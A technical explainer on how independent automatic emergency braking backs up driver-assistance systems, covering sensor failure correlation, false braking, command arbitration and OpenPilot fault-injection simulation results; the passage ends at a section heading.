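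The fusion rule also determines which kind of error is more common. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 5 percent of obstacles, independently. If AEB brakes when either one reports an obstacle, it misses 0.25 percent. If it brakes only when both do, it misses 9.75 percent, nearly twice as many as with one sensor. But requiring both reduces false braking. If each sensor independently reports a nonexistent obstacle once in 1,000 situations, AEB brakes falsely about once in 500 situations when either report is enough, and once in a million when both are required.

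Finally, two layers that share no parts can still fail together when the same conditions are bad for both. Suppose that AEB misses 5 percent of obstacles by day and 30 percent in the dark, and that a fifth of all obstacles appear in the dark. Its overall miss rate is 10 percent, as in the first example. If the Level 2 system is ten times as likely to miss an obstacle in the dark as by day, 71 percent of its misses happen in the dark. AEB then misses 23 percent of the obstacles that the Level 2 system misses, and the car crashes once per 4.4 million km instead of once per 10 million.

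Darkness is a weakness of current systems. In November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reported that in preliminary tests, 2025 models had difficulty avoiding contact in low light and at high speed. Other conditions affect several kinds of sensor at once. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), a paper from the supplier Mobileye, lists fog, heavy rain and snow as affecting both cameras and lidar.

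### How much the errors of neural networks overlap

The Mobileye paper nevertheless argues for redundant sensors, partly because testing a complete system for dangerous sensing mistakes would take more than a billion hours of driving, equivalent to recording 3.3 million cars for a year. If two subsystems fail independently, engineers can test each one to a much lower standard and multiply their failure probabilities.

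Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, examined what happens when the failures are not independent. For two subsystems that each fail with a small probability p, they derived:

probability that both fail ≈ ρp + p²

Here ρ is the correlation between the two subsystems' failures, which is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if they always occur together. If each subsystem fails once in 10,000 cases and ρ is 0, both fail together once in 100 million cases. If ρ is only 0.01, they fail together about once in a million. A second subsystem with that correlation can reduce failures at most a hundredfold, however reliable it is.

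They then measured the correlation in small image-recognition networks. For handwritten letters, two networks with the same training data had a correlation of 0.71. With separate training data, a different architecture and a different random starting point, it was still 0.58. For small photographs of animals and vehicles, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.65. Separate data accounted for nearly all of the reduction in correlation, but the networks trained that way were also less accurate on average.

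When two subsystems fail equally often, ρ plays the same role as the 40 percent in the worked example. The networks trained separately on letters were wrong about 10 percent of the time, so when one was wrong, the other was also wrong about 62 percent of the time. Their errors overlapped most where their confidence was highest, with correlations close to 1. A car that used its backup only when the main network's confidence was low would therefore miss the errors the two networks are most likely to share.

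Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks to make different mistakes. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but the individual networks became less accurate. Showing each network a three-dimensional digit from a different direction, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently but did not make the failures independent.

The experiments used digits and letters, and the paper acknowledges that its results do not carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ far more than two views of the same digit. The results make it unsafe to assume by default that failures are independent, but they don't provide a failure correlation to use for a real car.

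Measuring that correlation is hard. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in a million cases, engineers need about 3 million trials without a failure. If the system has two independent subsystems, engineers only need to show that each fails less than once in 1,000 cases, which takes about 3,700 trials per subsystem. But by the paper's formula, showing that the correlation is low enough to test the subsystems separately takes about 2.7 million paired trials, almost as many as testing the whole system. Knowledge of how the sensors work can make up for some of the missing data, since there are good physical reasons to expect that glare won't affect radar. It helps less with causes of failure that nobody has thought of.

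### Simple checkers and separate sensors

Engineers try to reduce the overlap by building the second layer differently from the first. In one pattern, called simplex, a simple controller supervises a complex one and takes over when the complex one would leave safe limits. *Perception simplex*, from the University of Illinois, applies this pattern to obstacle detection. Engineers cannot formally verify the neural networks that detect obstacles, so the paper proposes a fault-tolerant design for when a network misses one.

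A checker can be simpler than the main system because its task is narrower. The main system has to recognize a cyclist and predict where they will go, while the checker mainly has to determine whether something solid is in the car's path within its stopping distance. But a checker that responds only to shapes may also brake for a drifting plastic bag.

Engineers can also give each layer its own sensors. Mobileye's *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy* describes an automated vehicle whose main subsystem uses only cameras and whose backup uses radar and lidar. Each subsystem builds its own model of the surroundings, and Mobileye runs one fleet of development vehicles with only cameras and another with only radar and lidar. This is good evidence that each subsystem can drive without the other. But testing them in separate fleets shows how often each subsystem fails, while the formula requires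 the rate at which both fail on the same obstacle. Both subsystems also apply the same Mobileye safety rules, so a flaw in those rules could affect both.

The US robotaxi company Zoox (2026) combines a main driving system with a separate collision checker. The checker uses its own perception and algorithms to decide whether the main system's planned path is safe, and can intervene if it is not. According to the Zoox job advertisement *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, the checker processes raw sensor data with both geometric algorithms and deep learning. It therefore avoids errors that arise in the main system's software, but an error in the raw sensor data could still affect both. Both layers also use deep learning, which could allow the kind of correlation that Gottschalk and colleagues measured.

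In August 2026, Zoox published its method for judging whether its vehicles are safe enough. Zoox estimates how many miles its robotaxis drive per collision, injury and death, and requires the result to be significantly better than for human drivers. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) points out that Zoox has published neither the margin it requires nor the figure its fleet achieves. Zoox's description also gives no figure for how often the checker catches what the main system misses. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) cautions that the method is the company's own and not an independent certification.

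Zoox told Axios that 3 million miles of real-world driving give it high confidence in its predictions. That may be enough to predict minor collisions, but it is far too little to predict deaths. Germany had 4 road deaths per billion kilometers in 2019, according to Gottschalk and colleagues. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a robotaxi does better would take about 750 million km without a death, and Zoox has driven less than 1 percent of that. It therefore relies heavily on simulation. But a shared failure is most likely in scenarios that are hard for perception, and Zoox reports that these are difficult to reproduce accurately in synthetic simulation, so it stages them on closed courses.

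In July 2026, Zoox recalled its whole fleet of 105 vehicles after such a scenario in Las Vegas, where one of its robotaxis entered the scene of a fire because it did not detect the thick smoke. It is unclear from The Next Web's account whether the collision checker reacted. Smoke is not a solid obstacle, so the checker could have worked as designed and still let the vehicle drive on.

### What false braking costs

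AEB would miss fewer obstacles if it braked on weaker evidence, but it would also brake unnecessarily more often. Real emergencies are so rare that even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a car passes 20 objects per kilometer that its software could mistake for obstacles, and needs AEB once in 500,000 km. It then passes 10 million harmless objects for every real emergency. If the software misjudges one in a million of them, the car brakes unnecessarily ten times for every real emergency.

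The main physical danger of unexpected braking is a collision from behind, but one recent US investigation found little evidence of this. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed its inquiry into Model 3 and Model Y cars in July 2026. The agency had 300 reports when it opened the case, then received 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released software updates in early 2022. NHTSA found that the cars stayed in their lanes and that the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision.

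These are counts of complaints, and drivers may not report every incident. The inquiry also covered unexpected slowing in general, so the numbers don't measure how often AEB brakes falsely. The decline does suggest that software changes can make the problem less common.

Heavy trucks can have the same fault. Land Line's *NHTSA unveils automatic emergency braking proposal for light vehicles* reported an investigation of about 250,000 Freightliner Cascadia trucks after 18 complaints that AEB had braked with no obstacle on the road.

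The danger is much greater if a car stops completely in fast traffic. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two freeway crashes in October 2025 in which vehicles hit a Tesla that had stopped in a traffic lane. Both Teslas had driver assistance engaged, and both drivers died. Tesla redacted its accounts of the crashes, so it is not known whether false braking played any part.

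Designers limit false braking partly by delaying hard braking, which leaves less distance to stop at high speed. They can also make AEB ignore some stationary objects. Radar detects signs, bridges and guardrails along the road, and its coarse resolution makes it hard to tell a bridge above the lane from a truck parked in it. Filtering out stationary objects prevents many false alarms, but it can also remove a real obstacle. *Collaborative Perception for Connected and Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives a secondhand account of a fatal Tesla crash in California in which the sensors detected a concrete barrier but the software classified it as harmless because it was stationary. If ACC and AEB both use such a filter, it is another reason they can fail together.

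### How early AEB should brake

Carmakers and NHTSA disagree about how much false braking is acceptable. The coming US standard requires the car to avoid touching the target in every test, but does not prescribe when AEB must brake. Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, which would let AEB brake slightly later.

NHTSA calculated that allowing this in the pedestrian tests would cause one more death, three more serious injuries and over 2,000 more minor injuries a year. It valued the loss at $179 million, or 4.9 percent of the benefits of pedestrian AEB. The carmakers' proposal would therefore be reasonable if it prevented a substantial amount of false braking, but they provided no evidence that it would.

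NHTSA prefers to deal with false braking through investigations and recalls, since a few standard tests cannot cover every situation that might trigger it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation called this unfair, because carmakers might have to recall cars for a side effect of meeting the standard. NHTSA replied that the standard does not require any car to brake without cause. Recalls let the agency judge each design on its record in traffic, but only after drivers have experienced the problem.

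Drivers who find AEB annoying may switch it off. The US standard bans a control whose only purpose is to disable AEB, except for law enforcement. Volkswagen argued against the ban with data from more than 30,000 cars in Europe, where such a control is allowed. Drivers switched AEB off more than ten times in only 0.2 percent of the cars, and on fewer than 0.005 percent of trips. NHTSA objected that roads and driving habits differ in the United States. The data suggest that European drivers tolerated their systems well, but those cars met the UN rule and were not necessarily tuned to brake as early as the US standard may require.

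When NHTSA proposed the two-year delay in November 2026, it argued that carmakers needed time to make the systems reliable enough for drivers to trust, and it was still asking the public for data on false braking. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, which called the delay unnecessary and a danger to everyone on the road. The harm from waiting is easier to estimate than the harm from going ahead, because NHTSA has figures for the injuries that better AEB would prevent but none for the crashes that additional false braking would cause.

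### Which command wins

AEB may correctly detect an obstacle while the driver or the automation is still commanding power. The car then needs an arbitration rule that determines which command takes effect. In ordinary cars the driver can override AEB, typically by pressing the accelerator or steering. This protects against false braking, but a driver who presses the accelerator by mistake can also cancel a correct emergency stop.

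In the worked example with a 40 percent overlap, AEB prevents a crash in 54 percent of upstream misses. If an override cancels one in ten of those successful stops, AEB's probability of failure rises from 0.46 to 0.51, and the car crashes once per 1.9 million km.

Automation complicates the rule that a driver's pedal input can override AEB. Suppose a Level 2 system wrongly accelerates toward a stopped vehicle. If the arbitration software handles that throttle command as if it came from the driver, AEB may not brake to correct the error. To avoid this, the car has to distinguish the driver's commands from the Level 2 system's and let AEB override only the latter.

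Zoox's patents give the backup more authority. *Perception collision avoidance* (2021) describes an independent secondary system that takes control of the vehicle when it detects a potential collision or when the primary system has an error. *Collision Avoidance System With Trajectory Validation* (King, Packer and colleagues, 2022) describes a secondary system that also checks the primary system's operation. This prevents a faulty planner from overruling the secondary system. But a robotaxi has no driver to press the accelerator after a false alarm, so it can be left stopped in traffic.

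The simplest rule for braking is to apply the strongest braking that any layer requests. If one layer misses an obstacle, another can still stop the car, but the car also brakes for every false alarm. Steering has no equivalent rule. If one layer steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, combining their commands could send the car straight into it. The car has to follow one layer, which is safe only if that layer has correctly identified free space.

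## A simulated driver assistance system with faulty perception: forward and lateral results

Researchers can seldom tell from crash records how often AEB fails after a car's perception has failed. In a simulation, they can cause the perception failure and repeat the same drive with different backstops. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, using OpenPilot, an open-source Level 2 system that combines ACC with ALC. It runs on a camera device that owners connect to their cars, supports more than 300 car models and has over 10,000 users.

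When OpenPilot misjudged the distance to the vehicle ahead, independent AEB prevented every accident, but shared-input AEB prevented less than 20 percent. When OpenPilot steered wrongly, both kinds of AEB prevented about 40 percent of accidents, because a vehicle happened to be ahead and AEB braked for it.

### How the experiment worked

The team connected OpenPilot 0.9.7 to the MetaDrive driving simulator. OpenPilot's neural network used simulated camera images to estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead and the curvature of the path to follow. Its control software turned these estimates into throttle, brake and steering commands, and the simulator moved the car and produced the next image. Errors therefore carried over, so a car that braked too late was closer to the obstacle at the next step. Each run lasted 100 seconds.

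In all six scenarios the car cruised at 50 mph (80 km/h) on a dry highway and caught up with a slower vehicle in its lane, the lead vehicle. The team first ran each scenario 20 times without any fault or backstop:

| Scenario | What the lead vehicle does | Accidents without a fault | Lowest TTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Drives at 30 mph | 0 of 20 | 5.70 s |
| S2 | Speeds up from 30 to 40 mph | 0 of 20 | 5.27 s |
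| S3 | Slows from 40 to 30 mph | 1 of 20 | 3.71 s |
| S4 | Drives at 30 mph, then brakes suddenly to a stop | 10 of 20 | 0.85 s |
| S5 | Drives at 30 mph while another vehicle cuts in | 1 of 20 | 2.33 s |
| S6 | Drives at 30 mph, then changes lanes, revealing another vehicle at 30 mph | 0 of 20 | 5.44 s |

OpenPilot crashed in half of the S4 runs in which its data had no faults. According to Chen and colleagues, these crashes happened particularly when the lead vehicle braked abruptly on a curve. OpenPilot had not slowed down before the curve, and when the collision warning sounded, too little distance remained to avoid a crash. Its steering also left small margins, and in S3 the car came within 7 centimeters of a lane line.

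The team then added three types of fault. In the first, the distance to the lead vehicle was wrong by 10 to 38 meters once the true distance fell below 80 meters, with the largest error at close range. In the second, the curvature was wrong by 3 percent, enough to change the steering angle by up to 10 degrees. The third combined both errors. The car started either 60 or 230 meters behind the lead vehicle. The team ran every combination ten times, for a total of 120 runs per fault type.

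Chen and colleagues took the size of these errors from earlier research on deliberate interference with perception. The cause of a wrong distance makes no difference to AEB, so the results also apply to ordinary misjudgments of the same size and duration. The results don't show how often such misjudgments occur.

Each run could end in a forward collision with the lead vehicle or in a lateral accident, in which the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it. The team tested each fault with AEB off, with shared-input AEB and with independent AEB. The runs with AEB off also represent some real cars, which disable their own AEB while OpenPilot is driving.

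### What AEB prevented by itself

Without a backstop, every run with a fault ended in an accident. With AEB as the only backstop, these shares of the accidents did not happen:

| Wrong value | Independent AEB | Shared-input AEB |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 100% (120 runs) | 19.17% (23 runs) |
| Curvature | 40.83% (49 runs) | 40.00% (48 runs) |
| Both | 41.67% (50 runs) | 25.83% (31 runs) |

When the distance input was wrong, AEB that shared this input failed because it didn't activate. It braked in 23 of the 120 runs, the same number that ended without an accident, so its braking was strong enough whenever it began.

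The fault could keep AEB from braking by inflating the perceived distance to the lead vehicle. Suppose the lead vehicle is 20 meters ahead and the car is closing at 20 mph, or 8.9 m/s. The true TTC is 2.2 seconds, but if the fault adds 38 meters, AEB calculates a TTC of 6.5 seconds and doesn't brake. In the simulation, OpenPilot's camera could no longer detect the lead vehicle within about 2 meters, and the car accelerated into it.

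The 19 percent figure also overstates how well shared-input AEB prevented frontal collisions. Without AEB, the distance fault led to 99 forward collisions and 21 lateral accidents, some of them because the car took curves too fast. Shared-input AEB eliminated the lateral accidents, but 97 runs still ended in a forward collision. The net reduction in forward collisions was therefore only two, though some runs may have changed from one type of accident to the other.

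*Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) also supports the finding that separate data matter. It tested an early version of OpenPilot that used radar as well as a camera. Corrupting only the camera's distance estimate caused no hazards because the radar data were intact, but corrupting both could cause hazards.

The 100 percent result for independent AEB assumes a perfect second sensor, because the simulation always gave this AEB the true distance. In tests of real systems, Taylor (2024), in *Brake Response Times of Advanced Emergency Braking Systems*, drove ten production cars toward a pedestrian dummy that emerged from behind a fence, in daylight and on a dry surface. AEB did not react in 12 of 207 runs, all 12 with the same two cars. A pedestrian is a harder target than a car, but a backstop with that miss rate would prevent at most about 94 percent of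 accidents.

### Why independence hardly mattered when the steering was wrong

The curvature fault did not affect the distance data, so shared-input and independent AEB calculated the TTC from equally good data. Their results differed by one run out of 120.

Neither version used the position of the lane lines. AEB braked because the car was closing on the lead vehicle, which Chen and colleagues attribute to OpenPilot accelerating aggressively toward it. In some runs, the braking stopped the car before it drifted out of its lane, although it did not correct the car's path (see the section on physics).

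These successes required a lead vehicle, which every scenario included. This AEB would not have braked on an empty road. The 40 percent therefore reflects how often a vehicle was close enough ahead at the right moment in these six scenarios, and is not an estimate of how often AEB prevents lane departures in general.

When both values were wrong, independent AEB again prevented more accidents than shared-input AEB. There were no forward collisions and 70 lateral accidents with independent AEB, compared with 8 and 81 with shared-input AEB. More than half of the difference was in lateral accidents, because AEB could stop the car in its lane only if it had an accurate distance to the lead vehicle.

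The team also tested a basic backstop that could steer. They trained a small neural network on fault-free driving and let it take over both speed and steering when its commands differed too much from OpenPilot's. The network received correct data throughout. With the distance fault, it cut forward collisions from 99 to 2, but runs ending in a lateral accident rose from 21 to 79. It prevented 32.5 percent of all accidents under this fault, far fewer than independent AEB. With the curvature fault it prevented 40 percent, about the same as AEB, which cannot steer. A better network might do much more, but a backstop that controls the steering can also cause accidents.

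### An AEB that brakes unusually early

How often a lead vehicle triggers AEB depends on how early AEB is set to brake. The simulated system had three stages, each with a threshold that depended on the car's own speed v:

| Stage | Braking begins when TTC falls below | At 50 mph | Braking force |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | v ÷ 3.8 | 5.9 s | 90% |
| Second | v ÷ 5.8 | 3.9 s | 95% |
| Third | v ÷ 9.8 | 2.3 s | 100% |

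Each threshold is the time the car would take to stop at a deceleration of 3.8, 5.8 or 9.8 m/s². *Autonomous Emergency Braking with Sensor Fusion*, a teaching example from the engineering software company MathWorks, uses the same stopping-time logic, with partial braking followed by full braking.

Chen and colleagues followed a design from *Autonomous Vehicle with Emergency Braking Algorithm Based on Multi-Sensor Fusion* (Alsuwian, Saeed and Amin, 2022). That design has the same thresholds, but it brakes at only 3.8 m/s² in the first stage and 5.8 m/s² in the second, and it starts early because the first stage is gentle. The version in the OpenPilot study kept the early start but applied 90 percent of full force from the beginning.

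This leaves a large safety margin. If the car is driving at 50 mph and the lead vehicle at 30 mph, a TTC of 5.9 seconds corresponds to a gap of 53 meters. Braking at 9 m/s², the car needs less than 5 meters of that gap to match the lead vehicle's speed. Even if the lead vehicle were stationary, the car could wait to brake until the TTC fell to about 1.2 seconds.

Production cars brake much later than the simulated system. For *Progression of Automatic Emergency Braking Technology* (2024), the US motoring association AAA drove four SUVs and crossovers toward a stationary dummy car. At 45 mph, automatic braking began at a TTC of 1.8 to 2.4 seconds, while the simulated system's first stage would begin at 5.3 seconds. At 55 mph, braking began at 1.2 to 2.6 seconds, when it began at all, compared with 6.5 seconds for the simulated first stage. Only the simulated system's third stage, at 2.1 seconds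 for 45 mph, begins about as late as braking did in these cars.

A regulator might not allow such early braking. UNECE's *Regulation No 131* (2014), the UN rule for trucks and buses, prohibits emergency braking before the TTC has fallen to 3 seconds in its tests, which also take place at 80 km/h. The rule does not apply to cars, but it shows that a threshold of 5.9 seconds is far from accepted practice.

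In traffic, the simulated AEB would probably brake unnecessarily quite often. Even without a fault, the lowest TTC in every scenario was below 5.9 seconds, and in S1, S2 and S6 the car was in no danger of a collision. AEB might not have braked in all of these cases, because its threshold falls as the car slows and is 4.7 seconds at 40 mph. But Chen and colleagues report no fault-free runs with AEB switched on, so their results show the benefit of early braking but not how often AEB would brake unnecessarily.

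The early threshold probably has little effect on the main result for the distance fault. In most scenarios the closing speed was only 10 to 20 mph, which a production AEB with correct data can handle from a TTC of 2 seconds. S4 is harder because the lead vehicle comes to a complete stop. In AAA's tests, three of the four cars avoided a stationary target in every run at 45 mph, but none of those three avoided it at 55 mph. The simulated speed lies between those two speeds, so an independent production AEB might not have prevented every accident.

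The lateral results are more sensitive to the threshold. In half of the runs, the car started 60 meters behind the lead vehicle. At 50 mph behind a vehicle going 30 mph, it would reach the 53-meter mark in less than a second. An AEB with a TTC threshold of 2 seconds would not brake until the gap was 18 meters, and by then the car might have left its lane.

The car might also never get that close to the lead vehicle. With the curvature fault, ACC still has the correct distance and can slow the car as usual. Without a fault, the TTC fell below 2.4 seconds only in S4 and S5. If OpenPilot approaches the lead vehicle in much the same way when only the curvature is wrong, a production AEB would rarely brake in the other four scenarios and would prevent well below 40 percent of lateral accidents.

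### Adding a driver

A human is supposed to supervise a Level 2 system, so the simulation also includes a driver. The simulated driver brakes hard 2.5 seconds after a collision warning or another sign of danger, such as unexpected acceleration, a vehicle cutting in, or a gap shorter than a car's length. The driver steers back to the center of the lane 2.5 seconds after the car gives a lane departure warning or comes within 0.5 meters of a lane line.

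Some runs also included a safety check modeled on one in OpenPilot's hardware. It blocked commands outside a preset range, such as acceleration above 2 m/s² or braking above 3.5 m/s², but let through wrong commands within that range. When commands conflicted, AEB had the highest priority and the safety check had the lowest.

| Wrong value | Driver alone | Driver and safety check | Driver, check and shared-input AEB | Driver, check and independent AEB |
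|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 40.00% | 45.00% | 50.83% | 100% |
| Curvature | 48.33% | 45.83% | 47.27% | 53.33% |
| Both | 69.17% | 38.33% | 50.00% | 51.67% |

With both faults together, the driver alone prevented 69.17 percent of accidents, but adding the safety check and AEB surprisingly reduced this to between 50 and 52 percent. Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to AEB overriding the driver, who is better at preventing lateral accidents.

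The paper's data do not support this explanation. The driver and the safety check together had a prevention rate of only 38.33 percent without AEB, and adding AEB raised it. With shared-input AEB, prevention succeeded in 23 fewer runs than with the driver alone, but AEB activated in only 15 runs, so it could not account for the whole decline even if it had spoiled the driver's response every time.

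The safety check is also an odd explanation. It had the lowest priority, so it should not have restricted the driver, and it changed the result by 5 percentage points or less with either fault alone. The paper does not explain why it would have a much larger effect when both values are wrong.

The driver also did better against both faults together than against either one alone, which is strange. Chance is an unlikely reason, because the driver prevented a similar share, 68.33 percent, in separate runs with a reaction time of 2 seconds. The distance fault may have made the car speed up or follow too closely, prompting the driver to brake and stop the car before it left its lane. The driver braked in 64 percent of the runs with both faults, but in only 30 percent of those with the curvature fault alone.

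The curvature results give a better hint of a conflict. Independent AEB alone prevented 40.83 percent of accidents and the driver alone 48.33 percent. If their successes were unrelated, the two together would prevent about 69 percent, but with the safety check they prevented only 53.33 percent. AEB may have overridden the driver's steering in some runs, or both may have succeeded in the same runs, for example those where the car drifted slowly.

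Giving AEB priority over the driver is unrealistic, because the UN rule for cars, Regulation No. 152, requires carmakers to let the driver interrupt emergency braking. In a real car, the driver might be able to cancel AEB and steer, although few drivers would think to do so within a second or two.

Some of the published percentages contain errors. With the distance fault and the driver alone, forward collisions, lateral accidents and prevented accidents add up to 92 percent instead of 100. The 51.17 percent for forward collisions is probably a misprint of 59.17, which would bring the total to 100. The 47.27 percent for the curvature fault cannot come from 120 runs, but it matches 52 out of 110. The neural network's result with both faults, 23.08 percent, doesn't fit 120 runs either.

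These errors are too small to affect a contrast as large as 100 versus 19 percent, but they and the sample size are reasons not to read much into differences of a few points. For a result near 50 percent, 120 independent runs give a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the 120 runs are only 12 different situations repeated ten times each. In S4, for example, exactly half of the fault-free runs ended in a crash, which is what would happen if the car always crashed from one starting distance and never from the other.

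### Reaction time and road grip

The team repeated the runs with the driver alone and varied the reaction time:

| Wrong value | 1.0 s | 1.5 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | 3.0 s | 3.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 53.33% | 55.00% | 55.00% | 40.00% | 43.33% | 41.67% |
| Curvature | 77.50% | 55.83% | 58.11% | 48.33% | 52.50% | 40.00% |
| Both | 70.83% | 70.00% | 68.33% | 69.17% | 60.83% | 53.33% |

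Quick reactions helped most against wrong steering. A driver who responded within 1 second prevented more than three quarters of those accidents, compared with 40 percent for one who took 3.5 seconds. When the fault was wrong distance readings, even the fastest driver prevented little more than half of the accidents, while independent AEB prevented all of them.

AEB has an advantage partly because it reacts faster than the simulated driver. In Taylor's tests, AEB reached full braking a median of 1.17 seconds after the pedestrian appeared. The slowest run took 1.97 seconds, which is still less time than the simulated driver takes to begin braking.

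But a fixed delay is a crude model of how people brake. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (2016) argues that drivers in real traffic respond fairly quickly once the vehicle ahead visibly grows in their field of view, rather than slowly to a single moment when a hazard appears. The simulated driver can't do this. One of the signs that prompts it to brake is a gap of less than a car's length, which a car closing at 20 mph covers in about half a second. A driver who waits another 2.5 seconds brakes too late, but a real driver who was watching the road would probably have braked well before the gap became that small.

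In other respects the simulated driver is too reliable, because it never looks away and always reacts to a warning. Real drivers may look away or fail to react, and the system may not warn them at all. In *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, the early version of OpenPilot got into a hazardous situation without alerting the driver in 10.9 percent of the cases where a fault took effect. The driver results are therefore more useful for comparing fast and slow reactions than for predicting how often real drivers would prevent a collision.

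Finally, the team reduced the road's grip, with the driver, the safety check and shared-input AEB all active:

| Grip compared with a dry road | Wrong distance | Wrong curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50.83% | 47.27% |
| 75% | 51.65% | 44.17% |
| 50% | 47.50% | 45.83% |
| 25% | 43.33% | 18.33% |

Halving the grip, roughly the effect of heavy rain, made almost no difference, partly because the simulated AEB brakes so early. With half the grip, as in the earlier wet-road example, a car at 50 mph has to start braking for a stationary obstacle at a TTC of about 2.2 seconds, so the first threshold of 5.9 seconds leaves plenty of time. Production systems that start braking at about 2 seconds would be too late to avoid the collision.

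With grip reduced to a quarter of normal, comparable to an icy road, the share of prevented accidents barely fell further for the distance fault but fell sharply for the curvature fault. Steering back into the lane and following a curve both require sideways grip. With only about 2.5 m/s² of lateral acceleration available, a car at 50 mph cannot follow a curve with a radius of less than about 200 meters, however well the driver steers.

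The simulated rain and ice affected only the tires. MetaDrive has no direct way to change the weather or the light, and when the team altered the lighting with other software, OpenPilot drove worse even without a fault. On a real wet night, the camera would also be less reliable, so AEB that shares OpenPilot's input would lose accuracy too.

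## Other experiments with deliberate faults: where the error enters and what happens in a real car

AEB relies on the distance and closing speed of the object ahead, so it should correct a wrong throttle command more easily than a wrong distance. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*. They first made OpenPilot drive into the vehicle ahead by corrupting its camera data. Then they replayed the resulting throttle and brake commands with the camera data intact. AEB used OpenPilot's camera both times. AEB and the other safeguards together prevented 17 percent of collisions when the camera data were wrong and 66 percent when only the commands were wrong.

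### The same motion with and without a perception failure

The team ran OpenPilot in the CARLA driving simulator. The car started at 60 mph (97 km/h), 75 meters behind a slower vehicle, which drove at 35 or 50 mph or changed from one speed to the other. The camera error made this vehicle seem farther away than it was. Without safeguards, all 1,000 runs with the error ended in a collision.

As in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the safeguards were AEB with a collision warning, a check on OpenPilot's commands, and a simulated driver who took 2.5 seconds to react. Zhou and colleagues also tested wrong commands that they chose separately, in addition to the replayed ones:

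| Where the error entered | AEB | Collisions prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Camera data | On, with an independent camera | 51.3% |
| Camera data | On, sharing OpenPilot's camera | 17.4% |
| Camera data | Off | 17.4% |
| Commands chosen separately | On, sharing OpenPilot's camera | 79.7% |
| Commands chosen separately | Off | 18.1% |
| Commands replayed from the camera-error runs | On, sharing OpenPilot's camera | 65.5% |

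AEB did not change the number of collisions when it shared the corrupted camera. With the separately chosen wrong commands, the same AEB raised the number of prevented collisions from 181 to 797 in 1,000 runs.

The replayed commands give the fairest comparison because the car starts to move exactly as it did with the camera error, but AEB now has the correct distance and can brake as the gap closes. In this simulation, AEB braking also blocked every other command, including the faulty throttle. A real car would lose part of this advantage if a throttle command could cancel AEB.

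Wrong commands are dangerous when nothing checks them against the traffic ahead. In simulations by Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022, *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*), wrong throttle, brake and steering commands led to a hazard in 83.4 percent of runs, and OpenPilot gave no warning in 99.7 percent of those. The commands stayed within OpenPilot's normal limits, and the simulation did not include AEB. A hazard could be following too closely, stopping for no reason or leaving the lane, so not all would have ended in a crash.

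In these security studies, the researchers looked for the moments when an error does the most harm. In the 2025 experiment, the same kind of camera error caused a collision in only 3.5 percent of runs when its start time and duration were random. The results for deliberately timed errors are useful for comparing safeguards, but they greatly overstate how often an ordinary fault would lead to a crash.

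### Why independent AEB still failed in half of the runs

In the simulation by Chen and colleagues, independent AEB prevented every accident after a distance error. The safeguards prevented only 51.3 percent of accidents in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, who explain that the car's speed and distance changed so gradually that AEB activated too late.

A gradual error can delay AEB because TTC assumes constant speeds. If a car is 15 meters behind another vehicle and closing at 3 m/s, the TTC is 5 seconds. But if the car keeps accelerating at 2 m/s², the most that OpenPilot allows, it hits the vehicle after 2.7 seconds. An AEB that waits for a low TTC therefore starts with less time left before impact than its threshold suggests, and a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react can do almost nothing.

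But the delay does not fully explain the collisions. According to the published formula, this AEB applied full force at 60 mph once the TTC fell below 2.7 seconds, and began braking hard well before that. Behind a vehicle at a steady 35 mph, a TTC of 2.7 seconds corresponds to a gap of about 30 meters. Braking at 9 m/s², the car needs only 7 meters of that gap to match the other vehicle's speed, and even less if it is closing in more slowly.

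Something else probably went wrong in these runs. The independent camera may have misjudged distances too, whereas Chen and colleagues gave their AEB the true distance. The team had also checked its AEB only at speeds up to 58 km/h, but the experiment ran at 97 km/h.

The runs with replayed commands cast further doubt on the 51.3 percent figure. AEB had correct data in those runs too, and the car set off in the same way, but the safeguards prevented 65.5 percent of collisions. With 1,000 runs each, chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 14 points. The ranking is more reliable than the 51.3 percent figure, because AEB with its own data did far better than AEB with the corrupted data in both simulations.

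### Which sensors AEB uses in real cars

Zhou and colleagues looked up the AEB sensors of ten cars that OpenPilot supports, from model years 2017 to 2023. Seven, from Acura, Honda, Lexus and Toyota, use both a camera and radar. For the other three, a Buick, a Cadillac and a GMC, they list several possible layouts, some with a camera but no radar.

Camera errors can still affect AEB when the car also has radar. When the team fused simulated radar data with the camera data, the distance error shrank, but the car still crashed. Fusion produces a weighted average of the two measurements. If the camera counts for 70 percent and overstates the distance by 15 meters, the fused distance is still 10.5 meters too long even with perfect radar. In the team's simulations, errors of more than 10 meters were enough to make the car accelerate suddenly and crash.

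A list of sensors is therefore of little help in predicting how AEB would cope with a camera error. That also depends on whether AEB can brake on the radar reading alone, which carmakers seldom disclose.

### Vehicles that vanish and obstacles that don't exist

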